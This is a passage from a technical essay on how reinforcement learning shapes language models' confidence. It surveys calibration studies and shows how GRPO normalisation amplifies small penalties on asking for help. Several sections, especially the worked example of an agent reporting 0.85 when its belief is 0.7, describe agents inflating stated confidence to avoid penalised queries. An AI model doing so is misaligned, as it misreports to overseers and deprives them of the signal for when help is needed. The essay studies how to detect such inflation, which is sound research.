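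*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported more favorable results for the same model on medical licensing questions. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, they were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the older GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. But a new model can be much better calibrated than its predecessor even if post-training made the calibration of both worse.

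*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests three versions of a single model, Mistral-7B: the original, one after *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), and one after both SFT and *direct preference optimization* (DPO). SFT trains a model to reproduce example answers. DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The first two versions were better calibrated than the third, so calibration worsened mainly during DPO, the stage that used preferences.

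All these results concern probabilities that the models assigned to answers, and stated confidence can behave differently. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the two measures in five models trained with RLHF. Many such models did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the frequency of the most common answer as its probability. They also asked the models for a numerical confidence, either with a single answer or with each of four guesses. The table shows the ECEs on SciQ, a set of science questions.

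| Model | Frequency among ten samples | Stated confidence, one answer | Stated confidence, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

With a single answer, stated confidence was better calibrated than the model's probabilities in three models and worse in the two Claude models. With four guesses, it was better in all five. On trivia questions, stated confidence was better calibrated in every model even with a single answer, but for Claude 1 and Llama 2 it was less useful for choosing which answers to trust. Damage to a model's probabilities therefore need not carry over fully to the confidence it states. But Tian and colleagues did not measure stated confidence before RLHF, so their results don't show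 whether RLHF had inflated it too.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared versions of two publicly available models from before and after preference training. They had each version answer common-sense questions and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The earlier versions used a broad range of scores, while the later ones mostly gave high scores.

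The researchers suspected the reward model. To test it, they used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better answer and a worse one. They added an instruction to state confidence and attached a random score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. In one condition, the reward model compared two copies of the better answer that differed only in the score, and in another, two such copies of the worse answer.

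The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested consistently gave an answer a higher reward when it came with a high confidence score than with a low one, even if it was the worse of two answers. A reward model that encouraged calibration would reward the worse answer more when its confidence score was low. When the researchers gave the better answer a low score and the worse answer a high one, the models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they had without scores.

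Leng and colleagues then trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF. Across six sets of questions, ordinary PPO generally improved accuracy but worsened calibration and discrimination compared with the SFT models it started from. In further runs, the researchers added requests for a confidence score to some training prompts and used either the ordinary reward model or one they had retrained to prefer low confidence scores on worse answers. Training with the retrained reward model produced better calibration. Because the prompts were the same in both cases, the comparison supports the idea that the reward model's bias contributes to overconfidence (the section below on how to reward honest reports returns to such remedies).

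Training data for reward models rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the bias may come from a learned preference for assured wording that the models then applied to numbers, rather than directly from human dislike of low scores. The test also does not show which score a human rater would choose. The ordinary PPO runs used no instruction to state confidence, yet stated confidence became less accurate. Training therefore seems able to change the confidence a model reports even if those reports played no direct part in earning the reward.

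### Rewards for correct answers only

RLVR removes human preferences from the reward, but it does not lower a model's confidence in its wrong answers. Suppose a model attempts a problem four times, stating 95% and 90% confidence in its two right answers and 95% and 60% in its two wrong ones. GRPO penalizes the wrong answer at 95% no more than the one at 60%, so the model never learns that a confident error is worse than a hesitant one.

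Training may even raise the model's reported confidence. In this example, it makes a report of 90% more likely and one of 60% less likely, while its two effects on a report of 95% roughly cancel out. High reports become more common because they tend to accompany right answers. If all four attempts at a problem are wrong, the model learns nothing from them, even though expressing doubt matters most on such problems.

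Token probabilities become more extreme for a different reason, which is that a reward for correctness favors always giving the most likely answer. Suppose the answer to a type of question is "yes" 70% of the time, and a model cannot tell the cases apart. SFT on the correct answers trains the model to give "yes" a probability of 70%, which is calibrated. But a model that says "yes" at random 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one that always says "yes" is right 70% of the time. Rewarding correctness therefore pushes the probability of "yes" toward 100%. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make a general version of this argument in *Know When You're Wrong*. They argue that SFT trains a model to match the frequencies in its data, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates probability on whatever gets the highest reward, even if its advantage is small.

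In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tracked its confidence on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. During training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so its confidence differed little from one answer to another. Expected calibration error (ECE) can fall just because accuracy improves, so the researchers also calculated it using only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeded accuracy. This measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, which means most of the overconfidence was present before this training began.

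Two studies compared GRPO with SFT. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on common-sense questions and on content moderation. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on seven tasks. Both studies measured confidence from token probabilities.

| Model and test | Measure | Starting model | After SFT | After GRPO |
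|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, common-sense questions (Yaldiz and colleagues) | Accuracy | 67.5% | 68.6% | 73.7% |
| | ECE | 0.299 | 0.074 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-8B, common-sense questions (Yaldiz and colleagues) | Accuracy | 80.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| | ECE | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-4B, average of seven tasks (Xie and colleagues) | Accuracy | 78.2% | 82.0% | 80.6% |
| | ECE | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 |
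| | AUROC | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.809 |

GRPO left the models far more overconfident than SFT did, but ECE still fell slightly from its starting level in these comparisons, which both groups of researchers attribute mainly to better accuracy. Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO "degraded confidence reliability", but their comparison with the starting model does not support this. However, the starting model is a poor baseline for the effect of reinforcement learning, because Qwen3 models had already gone through GRPO before the experiment.

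The comparison by Yaldiz and colleagues also changed more than the type of reward. They trained the SFT models to answer directly, while the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning first. Once a model has written an argument that ends in B, the token "B" is almost certain to follow, even if the argument is likely to be wrong. When the researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models, the final answer had a probability above 0.99 in more than 94% of responses for every combination of model and dataset. GRPO can only reinforce responses that a model produces, and these models produced hardly any with moderate confidence. This kind of token probability reveals little about what the model believes, although other internal signals may reveal more (see the next section).

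Extreme confidence also makes a threshold hard to use, as Xie and colleagues found in a test that resembles an agent asking for help. A model answered trivia questions and then judged whether each answer was correct. The system looked up documents whenever the model's probability of "yes" was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that led to a lookup from 25% to only 31% with the starting model, but from 2% to 84% after SFT. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT model looked up documents for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain that looking them up for every question would have given.

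### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that training an overconfident model for accuracy conflicts with training it for calibration. They assume that right answers tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones. Making right answers more likely then also raises average confidence, but better calibration requires lowering it.

Their short proof accounts for the effect of changing confidence but not for the accompanying change in accuracy. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and reports 0.9 confidence when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 0.84, which is 0.44 too high. If it becomes right 50% of the time and otherwise reports as before, its average confidence rises to 0.85, but the excess falls to 0.35. Better accuracy similarly reduced ECE in the two comparisons with SFT.

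The evidence for a practical trade-off between accuracy and calibration is better. On AIME 2024, two earlier methods that combined correctness and calibration in one training signal produced much better calibration than GRPO but lower accuracy. Ma and colleagues propose rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. With this method, Qwen3-8B matched GRPO's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, and its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the starting model. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on how developers combine the two goals.

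### Search agents that became more cautious

Reinforcement learning can also make an agent less hasty. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer questions by searching for information. They compared an untrained baseline, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with four agents that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. A language model judged whether the evidence each agent had found was clear and sufficient.

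The baseline gave a final answer without ever finding good evidence in 63.1% of cases, compared with 35.3% for the trained agents. The opposite error, failing to answer despite having good evidence, rose from 3.0% to 8.5%. A combined measure of both errors improved only slightly, from 0.329 to 0.309. The trained agents had good reason to keep searching, because their answers were right 31.6% of the time with good evidence and 8.4% of the time without any support.

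None of these figures measures stated confidence. The agents could have become more cautious by adopting a higher threshold or by learning to recognize weak evidence. But the result fits the asking rule from the first section. If a reward for correct answers makes more information worth having, an agent can learn to seek it, and a penalty on each search or question reduces the benefit of doing so.

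### Confidence in current models

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests agents on general assistant tasks and airline customer service. It compares an agent's confidence on each task with whether the agent succeeded, using the method from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The leaderboard's *Key Findings* reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent frontier models, but discrimination has not improved consistently and in some cases has become worse. An overseer who uses a confidence threshold to decide which tasks need a question may therefore gain little from the improvement, because a threshold relies on confidence being higher on tasks the agent will complete than on tasks it will fail.

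Other tests from the same year found severe overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult programming tasks to three models current at the start of 2026. A second copy of each model estimated the chance that the first copy's work would succeed, at three points during the work and again after it was finished.

| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate at 25% of the steps | Estimate at 50% | Estimate at 75% | Estimate after finishing |
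|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

All three models were far too confident about finished work, but three-quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident by 10 percentage points. Its doubts would not have helped an overseer much, because its confidence predicted success barely better than chance (AUROC 0.52). Its confidence had fallen slightly further on the tasks it went on to complete than on those it failed. A rule that sent a query whenever confidence was low would have interrupted tasks it would complete about as often as tasks it would fail.

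The wording of a prompt can also change how much confidence a model reports, without further training. When Kaddour and colleagues told the second copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For the GPT model, confidence fell about equally on successes and failures, so the model's estimates were no better for distinguishing the two.

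Stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probabilities in 2023, but this is not always the case. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) covers models that got only 16% to 29% of questions right on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. The degree of overconfidence varied between tasks, so a model's overconfidence on one test may be a poor guide to its overconfidence on another.

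The latest models also differ widely in how readily they guess. The testing company Artificial Analysis lets models decline questions in its AA-Omniscience test and reports how often each model guessed on the questions it failed to answer correctly. In the tests of October and November 2026, some leading models mostly guessed on such questions, while others mostly declined them.

Xie and colleagues note that nearly all modern language models go through reinforcement learning at the end of their training. These differences therefore suggest that reinforcement learning does not inevitably lead to frequent guessing. But the rate of guessing depends on both a model's confidence and how confident it must be to answer. A model might rarely guess because it recognizes what it does not know, or because it declines most questions, including many it would have answered correctly.

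### Two ways for doubt to lose reward

In RLHF, a model can lose reward for expressing doubt because the reward model, which stands in for human raters, scores doubt lower. A penalty on asking for help can have the same effect even if nobody dislikes doubt. If an outside rule uses the agent's reported confidence to decide when to ask for help, reporting low confidence triggers a request and therefore the penalty. In both cases, training favors reporting higher confidence even if the model has learned nothing new about the task.

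Leng and colleagues show that RLHF can raise a model's stated confidence when the reward favors high confidence, and that changing the reward model reduces the problem. The experiments with prompts could not show this effect of training, which makes it more plausible that a query charge would also affect stated confidence through training. The RLVR findings show that a reward for correctness does not prevent this. Unless developers also score the confidence reports for accuracy, nothing in that reward offsets the benefit of avoiding a charge.

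These findings cannot show how strongly a penalty on asking for help would affect reported confidence, and the effect may take a different form. When a reward model gives higher rewards for high confidence scores, the model being trained has a reason to sound more confident about everything. A penalty on asking matters only when the agent's reported confidence would trigger a request for help. In the earlier example, it gave the agent a reason to exaggerate only beliefs between 0.5 and 0.8, although the habit of exaggerating might spread to other cases, as it seems to have done in the ordinary PPO runs. An agent that decides for itself when to ask has no need to exaggerate its confidence.

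Overconfidence from earlier training can also mask the effect of a penalty or be mistaken for it. Suppose a model's actual confidence is 0.7, but RLHF has led it to report 0.85. If only reports below 0.8 trigger a query, the model already avoids querying, so a penalty gives it no reason to exaggerate further. A researcher who added a penalty and then found the model overconfident might wrongly blame the penalty. A better test would train two copies of the model from the same starting point, one with an excessive penalty and one with a penalty equal to the burden a query places on the overseer. Removing the second copy's penalty entirely would make the comparison worse, because that copy would then have a reason to understate its confidence.

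## How can one tell whether belief, report or threshold has changed?

If an agent asks for help less often after training, a researcher cannot tell from its query log whether it has learned more, begun to overstate its confidence, or started acting at lower confidence than before. Training two copies with different penalties for asking would show whether the penalty made a difference, but not which of these changes it caused. To find that out, the researcher needs a measure of the agent's belief besides the confidence report in question. Researchers have used repeated attempts at the same task, the model's internal signals, and confidence reports that have no consequences for the model.

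### Repeated attempts

The simplest approach is to let the agent attempt tasks without help and count how often it is right. This requires tasks with known answers, and it cannot measure belief on a single task. Suppose the agent with the sales report believes with probability 0.7 that head-office time is correct. If it always acts on its best guess, it will give the same answer every time, so its accuracy on that task will be either 0% or 100%. The 70% appears only as an average over many similar tasks.

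When the correct answers are unknown, a researcher can measure how often a model's repeated attempts at a question agree. But a model with a firm misconception will also repeat the same wrong answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to two models and compared each answer with three further attempts. All three attempts supported four of the nine wrong answers from one model and two of the eight from the other. Agreement also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.77 and 0.79 for the two models, against 0.96 and 0.94. These figures are rough because there were so few errors, and harder questions can change which measure does better. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and a true-or-false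 self-check on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement correlated most strongly with correctness, stated confidence was the most useful for choosing which answers to keep, and none of the three was reliable enough to use alone.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's answers agree more often without adding any knowledge. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), the entropy of a model's outputs, a measure of how varied they are, fell steadily during training. This resembles the earlier example of a model that learns to say "yes" every time instead of 70% of the time. A researcher who compared agreement before and after training could mistake the increase for new knowledge.

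### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Researchers can train one to predict whether the model's answer will be right, without changing the model.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports such a probe for a model with 8 billion parameters trained to forecast news events. The probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% came true 44% of the time. But the probe and the stated confidence were about equally good at separating forecasts that came true from those that didn't, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was therefore better mostly because its figures were better scaled, and correcting the stated figures might have achieved much the same. The gap in ECE was wider for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash (0.054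 against 0.287) and GLM-4.5-Air (0.102 against 0.255).

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference in two models that reason before they answer. They trained a probe on activations from the point between the reasoning and the answer, using 10,000 trivia questions, then tested it on new trivia questions and three other sets of factual questions. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

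| Question set | Model's accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Across both models, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the stated confidence. The probe was also better at separating correct from incorrect answers in every comparison. On EntityQuestions, for example, its AUROC was 0.913, against 0.812 for the stated confidence. Rescaling the stated figures could not have improved the AUROC in this way, so the activations held information about correctness that the stated confidence left out.

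A probe is an imperfect measure of belief because it learns from known answers how often this particular model is right, which the model itself may have had no chance to learn. The accuracy of its probabilities also depends on the material. On mathematics problems, the trivia probe of Xi and colleagues still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer accurate. It was also much better at identifying which questions a model could answer than at picking the right answer from several to the same question (AUROC of about 0.65 and 0.64 for the two models). That limitation matters less for an agent deciding whether to ask for help, since it mainly needs to recognize the tasks it cannot do.

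Training the agent may alter the activations that a probe reads. Xi and colleagues had to move one of their probes to a different layer when they raised only the sampling temperature. A researcher comparing an agent before and after training should therefore fit a separate probe to each version and check both against known answers.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) suggests a more basic limit. The researchers trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. On topics absent from the training data, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence. The researchers then compared the trained confidence with the *consistency* of the model's answers, meaning how concentrated its probability was on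 one option, right or wrong.

For Qwen3.5-9B on unfamiliar medical topics, confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, it correlated at 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. In general, the less a question resembled the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency. When a model reliably chose the same wrong option on an unfamiliar topic, its trained confidence was often high.

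Yax and colleagues suggest that errors of this kind may be impossible to detect from inside a model. They studied small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models or agents that can check their work might do better. But if the agent with the sales report has learned a false rule about time zones and applies it without hesitation, repeated attempts, a probe and an honest report could all indicate that the agent is probably right. Someone would have to check the sales figures to find the mistake.

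### Changing the stated figure alone

Other experiments have changed what a model reports without changing its answers. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, had two models with about 3 billion parameters answer a question and then, in a separate step, rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model gave a wrong answer with high confidence, the researchers replaced it with the correct answer and asked for the rating again. This sometimes lowered the rating, and they used those cases to trace which parts of the network were raising it.

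The parts responsible were few and mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted ten components during the rating step, the ECE of Qwen2.5-3B on one set of questions fell from 0.492 to 0.111 at the best of the six strengths they tried. They made the adjustment after the model had answered, so it could not have affected accuracy.

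For the other model, Llama 3.2 3B, a strong adjustment reduced ECE from 0.570 to 0.020 but gave a slightly worse Brier score than a milder one (0.161 against 0.146). This suggests that the final improvement in calibration came with some loss of discrimination, as with the flat agent in the first section's example.

Ordinary training can have a similarly narrow effect. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that made a model's stated confidence much more accurate while leaving its internal representations almost the same by a standard measure of similarity. A reward that favored high reports might make stated confidence less accurate just as easily, although these experiments did not include one.

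### Reports when nothing depends on them

Another way to detect inflation is to ask for the agent's confidence twice, once in a neutral prompt where the number has no consequences and once when a low number brings a penalty. The Confidence Game made this kind of comparison. If the neutral report is honest, the difference between the two reports is the amount of exaggeration.

*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) used a similar design with tasks in which the correct belief is known. Each task hides a fact that is equally likely to be true or false and gives the model clues of stated reliability, so Bayes' rule determines the exact probability. The model first reported its answer and confidence without pressure. When a user then pressed it to change its answer without offering new evidence, Qwen2.5-7B did so 77% of the time. Changes to the prompt's style never altered its answer. When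 the researchers instead added evidence for the opposite answer, the model switched 98% of the time, and its new confidence was within about 0.02 of the correct probability on average. Its reports could therefore follow evidence closely and still change under pressure. Researchers using such tasks don't need a substitute for belief, but few real tasks come with an exact probability.

Confidence reported under neutral prompts also varies with wording. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in equivalent wordings, the stated confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers moved across a threshold of 0.8. A researcher therefore needs to know how much confidence differs between two neutral prompts before attributing a difference of a few points to a penalty. Stated confidence can also depend on when the question is asked. In *Not One Belief* (2026), changes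 in stated confidence during a conversation came mostly from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and depended on how many turns had passed rather than on the evidence.

More seriously, a neutral report may not measure belief at all. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence, without mentioning any later choice. The models then saw their answers again and decided whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". Reported confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Confidence calculated from token probabilities showed no such difference.

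If a model answers whenever its honest but noisy confidence estimate is high enough, that estimate will predict the decision to answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Kumaran tested this explanation in the models that answered without reasoning, by removing from stated confidence everything it had in common with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This is evidence against the explanation, provided the token probabilities capture most of the information a model has about its accuracy.

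In Gemma 4 31B, the activations immediately after an answer predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The model had not yet received any instruction about withholding answers. A probe trained on a model's decisions would therefore measure something quite different from one trained on its accuracy, and only the second is a reasonable substitute for belief. These results also make a higher neutral report ambiguous when accuracy has not improved. The agent may have learned to exaggerate, or it may have become more willing to act and its report may partly reflect that willingness.

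### What makes a model decline to answer

Whether a change in confidence changes what a model does is a separate question. In the experiment described earlier, Kumaran and colleagues altered activations in Gemma 3 27B. The model declined 28% of questions without this intervention, 66.5% under the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence.

The researchers estimated that 67% of the effect came from changes in confidence and 26% from changes in policy, meaning how likely the model was to decline at a given level of confidence. So an intervention aimed at confidence also changed something like the threshold. The 67% may be too high, because their measure of the change in confidence includes the probability the model assigns to declining, which is very close to the decision they wanted to explain.

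Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the cost of an error instead. They told ten models from 2025 that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining earned 0. Answering is then worthwhile only if confidence is at least

λ / (1 + λ).

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% when the penalty λ is 1, about 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100. The prompt gave the points but not the formula for the threshold. Across penalties from 0.1 to 100, the models' stated confidence hardly changed, and they continued to answer almost every question. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

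The researchers then applied the formula themselves, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was too low. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, this improved the average score of every model. GPT-5-nano's score rose from 0.156 to 0.264, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. On the still harder Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.688 to −0.004. But none of the ten models reached 0 there, the score for abstaining from every question, because their stated confidence was too inflated.

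These results are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues, because a model can decline the questions it is least sure of and still fail to change its threshold when errors are penalized more heavily. Kumaran and colleagues either told their models that it was better to be safe than sorry or gave them a threshold as a percentage, whereas Wang and colleagues left the models to work out a threshold from the points. Following a rule is easier than deriving one, but whether a model follows it still depends on the prompt. Gemma 3 27B mostly ignored the stated thresholds until Kumaran and colleagues reworded the instruction.

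In the second study, the penalty depended on whether a model answered and whether it was right, and stated confidence had no effect on the score. Even a model willing to misreport its confidence would have gained nothing by doing so. The steady confidence in that study is therefore not evidence that models resist the temptation to exaggerate. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that stated confidence may differ from a model's internal estimate, and that the internal estimate could fit the model's decisions better.

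### Diagnosing a falling query rate

To find out why an agent asks for help less often, a researcher can compare its old and new versions on tasks that neither was trained on. The agent should record its best guess on every task, even when it then asks for help. Otherwise, its measured accuracy would depend on which tasks it chose to attempt. The internal signal and the neutral report should come from prompts that offer no chance to ask. When Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in prompts that included a threshold and an option to decline, the measurements already reflected the model's decision.

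The table gives the pattern to expect if only one thing has changed.

| Measurement | Agent has learned | Agent has inflated its report | Agent has become stricter about asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | Higher | Same | Same |
| Internal signal, from a probe fitted to correctness | Higher, in line with accuracy | Same | Same |
| Neutral report | Higher, in line with accuracy | Same, or higher if exaggeration has become a habit | Same, or somewhat higher if it partly reflects willingness to act |
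| Report when a low figure triggers a charged query | Higher, in line with accuracy | Higher than accuracy supports | Same as the neutral report |
| Threshold for asking | Same | Same for reported confidence, lower for belief | Lower |

If an outside rule determines when the agent asks for help, the threshold is written down and anyone can check whether it has changed. If the agent decides for itself, a researcher has to infer the threshold from its choices. Kumaran and colleagues did this for GPT-4o by finding the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or decline, which was about 77%.

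Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, offers a partial check that needs no confidence reports at all. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to when language models act. For an agent that can ask, let H be the share of its right guesses on which it acts without asking, and F the share of its wrong guesses on which it does so. With z as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

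d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

*Sensitivity* (d′) measures how well the agent distinguishes its right guesses from its wrong ones when it chooses whether to act. The *criterion* (c) is higher when the agent is more cautious about acting. Suppose an agent used to act on 50% of its right guesses and 10% of its wrong ones, and now acts on 84% and 39%. Its sensitivity is about 1.28 both times, while its criterion has fallen from 0.64 to −0.36. It asks for help less because it is more willing to act, and it is no better at recognizing its mistakes. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a model judges damage to buildings, counts a change as a shift in criterion alone if c moves by more than 0.10 and d′ by no more than 0.10.

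This check cannot distinguish an inflated report from a lower threshold, because both make the agent act on weaker evidence. The formulas also assume that the evidence for right and wrong guesses follows two normal distributions with the same spread. If that assumption is false, d′ can change even when the agent's ability to tell right guesses from wrong ones has not.

An invented example shows how to combine the measurements when an agent has changed in more than one way. Before training, the agent's guesses on 1,000 test tasks are right 95% of the time on 400 tasks, 70% on another 400 and 40% on the last 200, and it reports these probabilities honestly. An outside rule queries a mentor whenever the agent reports less than 0.8, so the mentor is queried on 600 tasks. The mentor is always right, and each query reduces the overseer's utility by 0.2.

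The developer then trains the agent with an excessive penalty on queries. On 100 tasks in the middle group, the agent learns to find better evidence, and its accuracy rises to 90%. On the other 300, it is still right 70% of the time, but it reports a confidence of 0.85 whenever a low figure would trigger a penalized query.

| Measurement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 600 | 200 |
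| Accuracy without help | 74% | 76% |
| Mean internal signal | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Mean neutral report | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Mean report when queries carry a charge | 0.74 | 0.805 |
| Queries if the rule used the neutral report | 600 | 500 |
| Average score after queries | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The agent's reported confidence has risen by 6.5 points, but its accuracy has risen by only 2. A developer who looked only at the first two rows would miss this and see an agent that asks a third as often and guesses better. Applying the same threshold to the neutral reports would produce 500 queries, so learning accounts for 100 of the 400 missing queries and inflated reports account for the other 300. The overseer's average score has fallen from 0.86 to 0.84, whereas honest reports from the same agent would have raised it to 0.87.

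The developer can confirm this by checking the agent's accuracy on the 300 tasks where the neutral report is below 0.8 and the charged report is above 0.8. If the agent were right 85% of the time on these tasks, an observed accuracy of 70% would be more than five standard errors below the expected value. With only 30 such tasks, the same result could plausibly be due to chance.

Now suppose the agent decides for itself when to ask, and after training it acts on those 300 tasks while still reporting 0.7. The query rate and the average score are the same as in the previous case, but the charged report now matches the neutral one at 0.76. Before training, the agent asked at 0.7 and acted at 0.95. It now asks at 0.4 and acts at 0.7, so its threshold has fallen from between 0.7 and 0.95 to between 0.4 and 0.7. Rewarding this agent for more accurate reports would not make it ask more often, because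 its reports are already accurate.

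## How does a penalty on questions act inside reinforcement learning?

The calculations so far apply to an agent that compares the expected reward of asking with that of acting alone. Reinforcement learning instead compares a handful of attempts at each task, and under GRPO this comparison can give a small penalty for a query the same effect as a large one.

### One update

Write the reward for an attempt as

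R = S − cN,

where S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, N is the number of queries, and c is the charge for each query. As the first section explained, GRPO measures each reward in standard deviations from the group's mean. That figure is the attempt's *advantage*, and training makes attempts with a positive one more likely.

Suppose the agent attempts the sales report eight times and fails every time. In two of the attempts it asked a question.

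| | Charge of 0.01 | Charge of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the two attempts that asked | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| Reward of the other six | 0 | 0 |
| Mean reward | −0.0025 | −0.125 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0043 | 0.217 |
| Advantage of the two that asked | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Advantage of the other six | +0.58 | +0.58 |

The larger penalty multiplies both the rewards and their standard deviation by fifty, so the advantages stay the same. Without a penalty, the eight rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from this task.

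Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TAR*, prove this cancellation for any group in which all attempts have the same task reward, whether they all failed or all succeeded. It weakens when the penalty is very small, because software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is one millionth, a penalty of 0.0001 still gives the askers −1.69. *TAP* (2026) shows that a single penalized attempt in a group of G gets −√(G − 1) however large the penalty, which is −2.65 in a group of eight. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026), the weight of a small bonus also roughly cancels whenever all the answers in a group agree.

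When some attempts succeed and others fail, the charge has little effect. If half of the eight succeed, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and dividing by it leaves a charge of 0.01 separating an asker from a non-asker with the same result by only 0.02. In the group of failures, the gap is 2.31. This difference helps explain why researchers disagree about mild penalties. Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Act Wisely* that variation in accuracy overwhelms the effect of mild penalties, while Xu and colleagues find that even small ones do damage. Both can be right, because the effect depends on how many groups contain both successes and failures.

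Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation on agents that carry out household tasks in a text simulation. Besides the reward for success, the agents earned a small reward for predicting what they would observe next, with a weight of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. The advantages were about equally large at all three weights, and the agents ended up completing at most 1% of their tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, agents with the prediction reward did as well as agents without it.

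That experiment did not penalize questions. All of its agents faced a small penalty for invalid actions, which the division can also amplify, yet the agents without the prediction reward trained normally. Amplifying a penalty is harmless if the agent never needs the penalized action, but an agent sometimes needs to ask questions.

### The threshold that training produces

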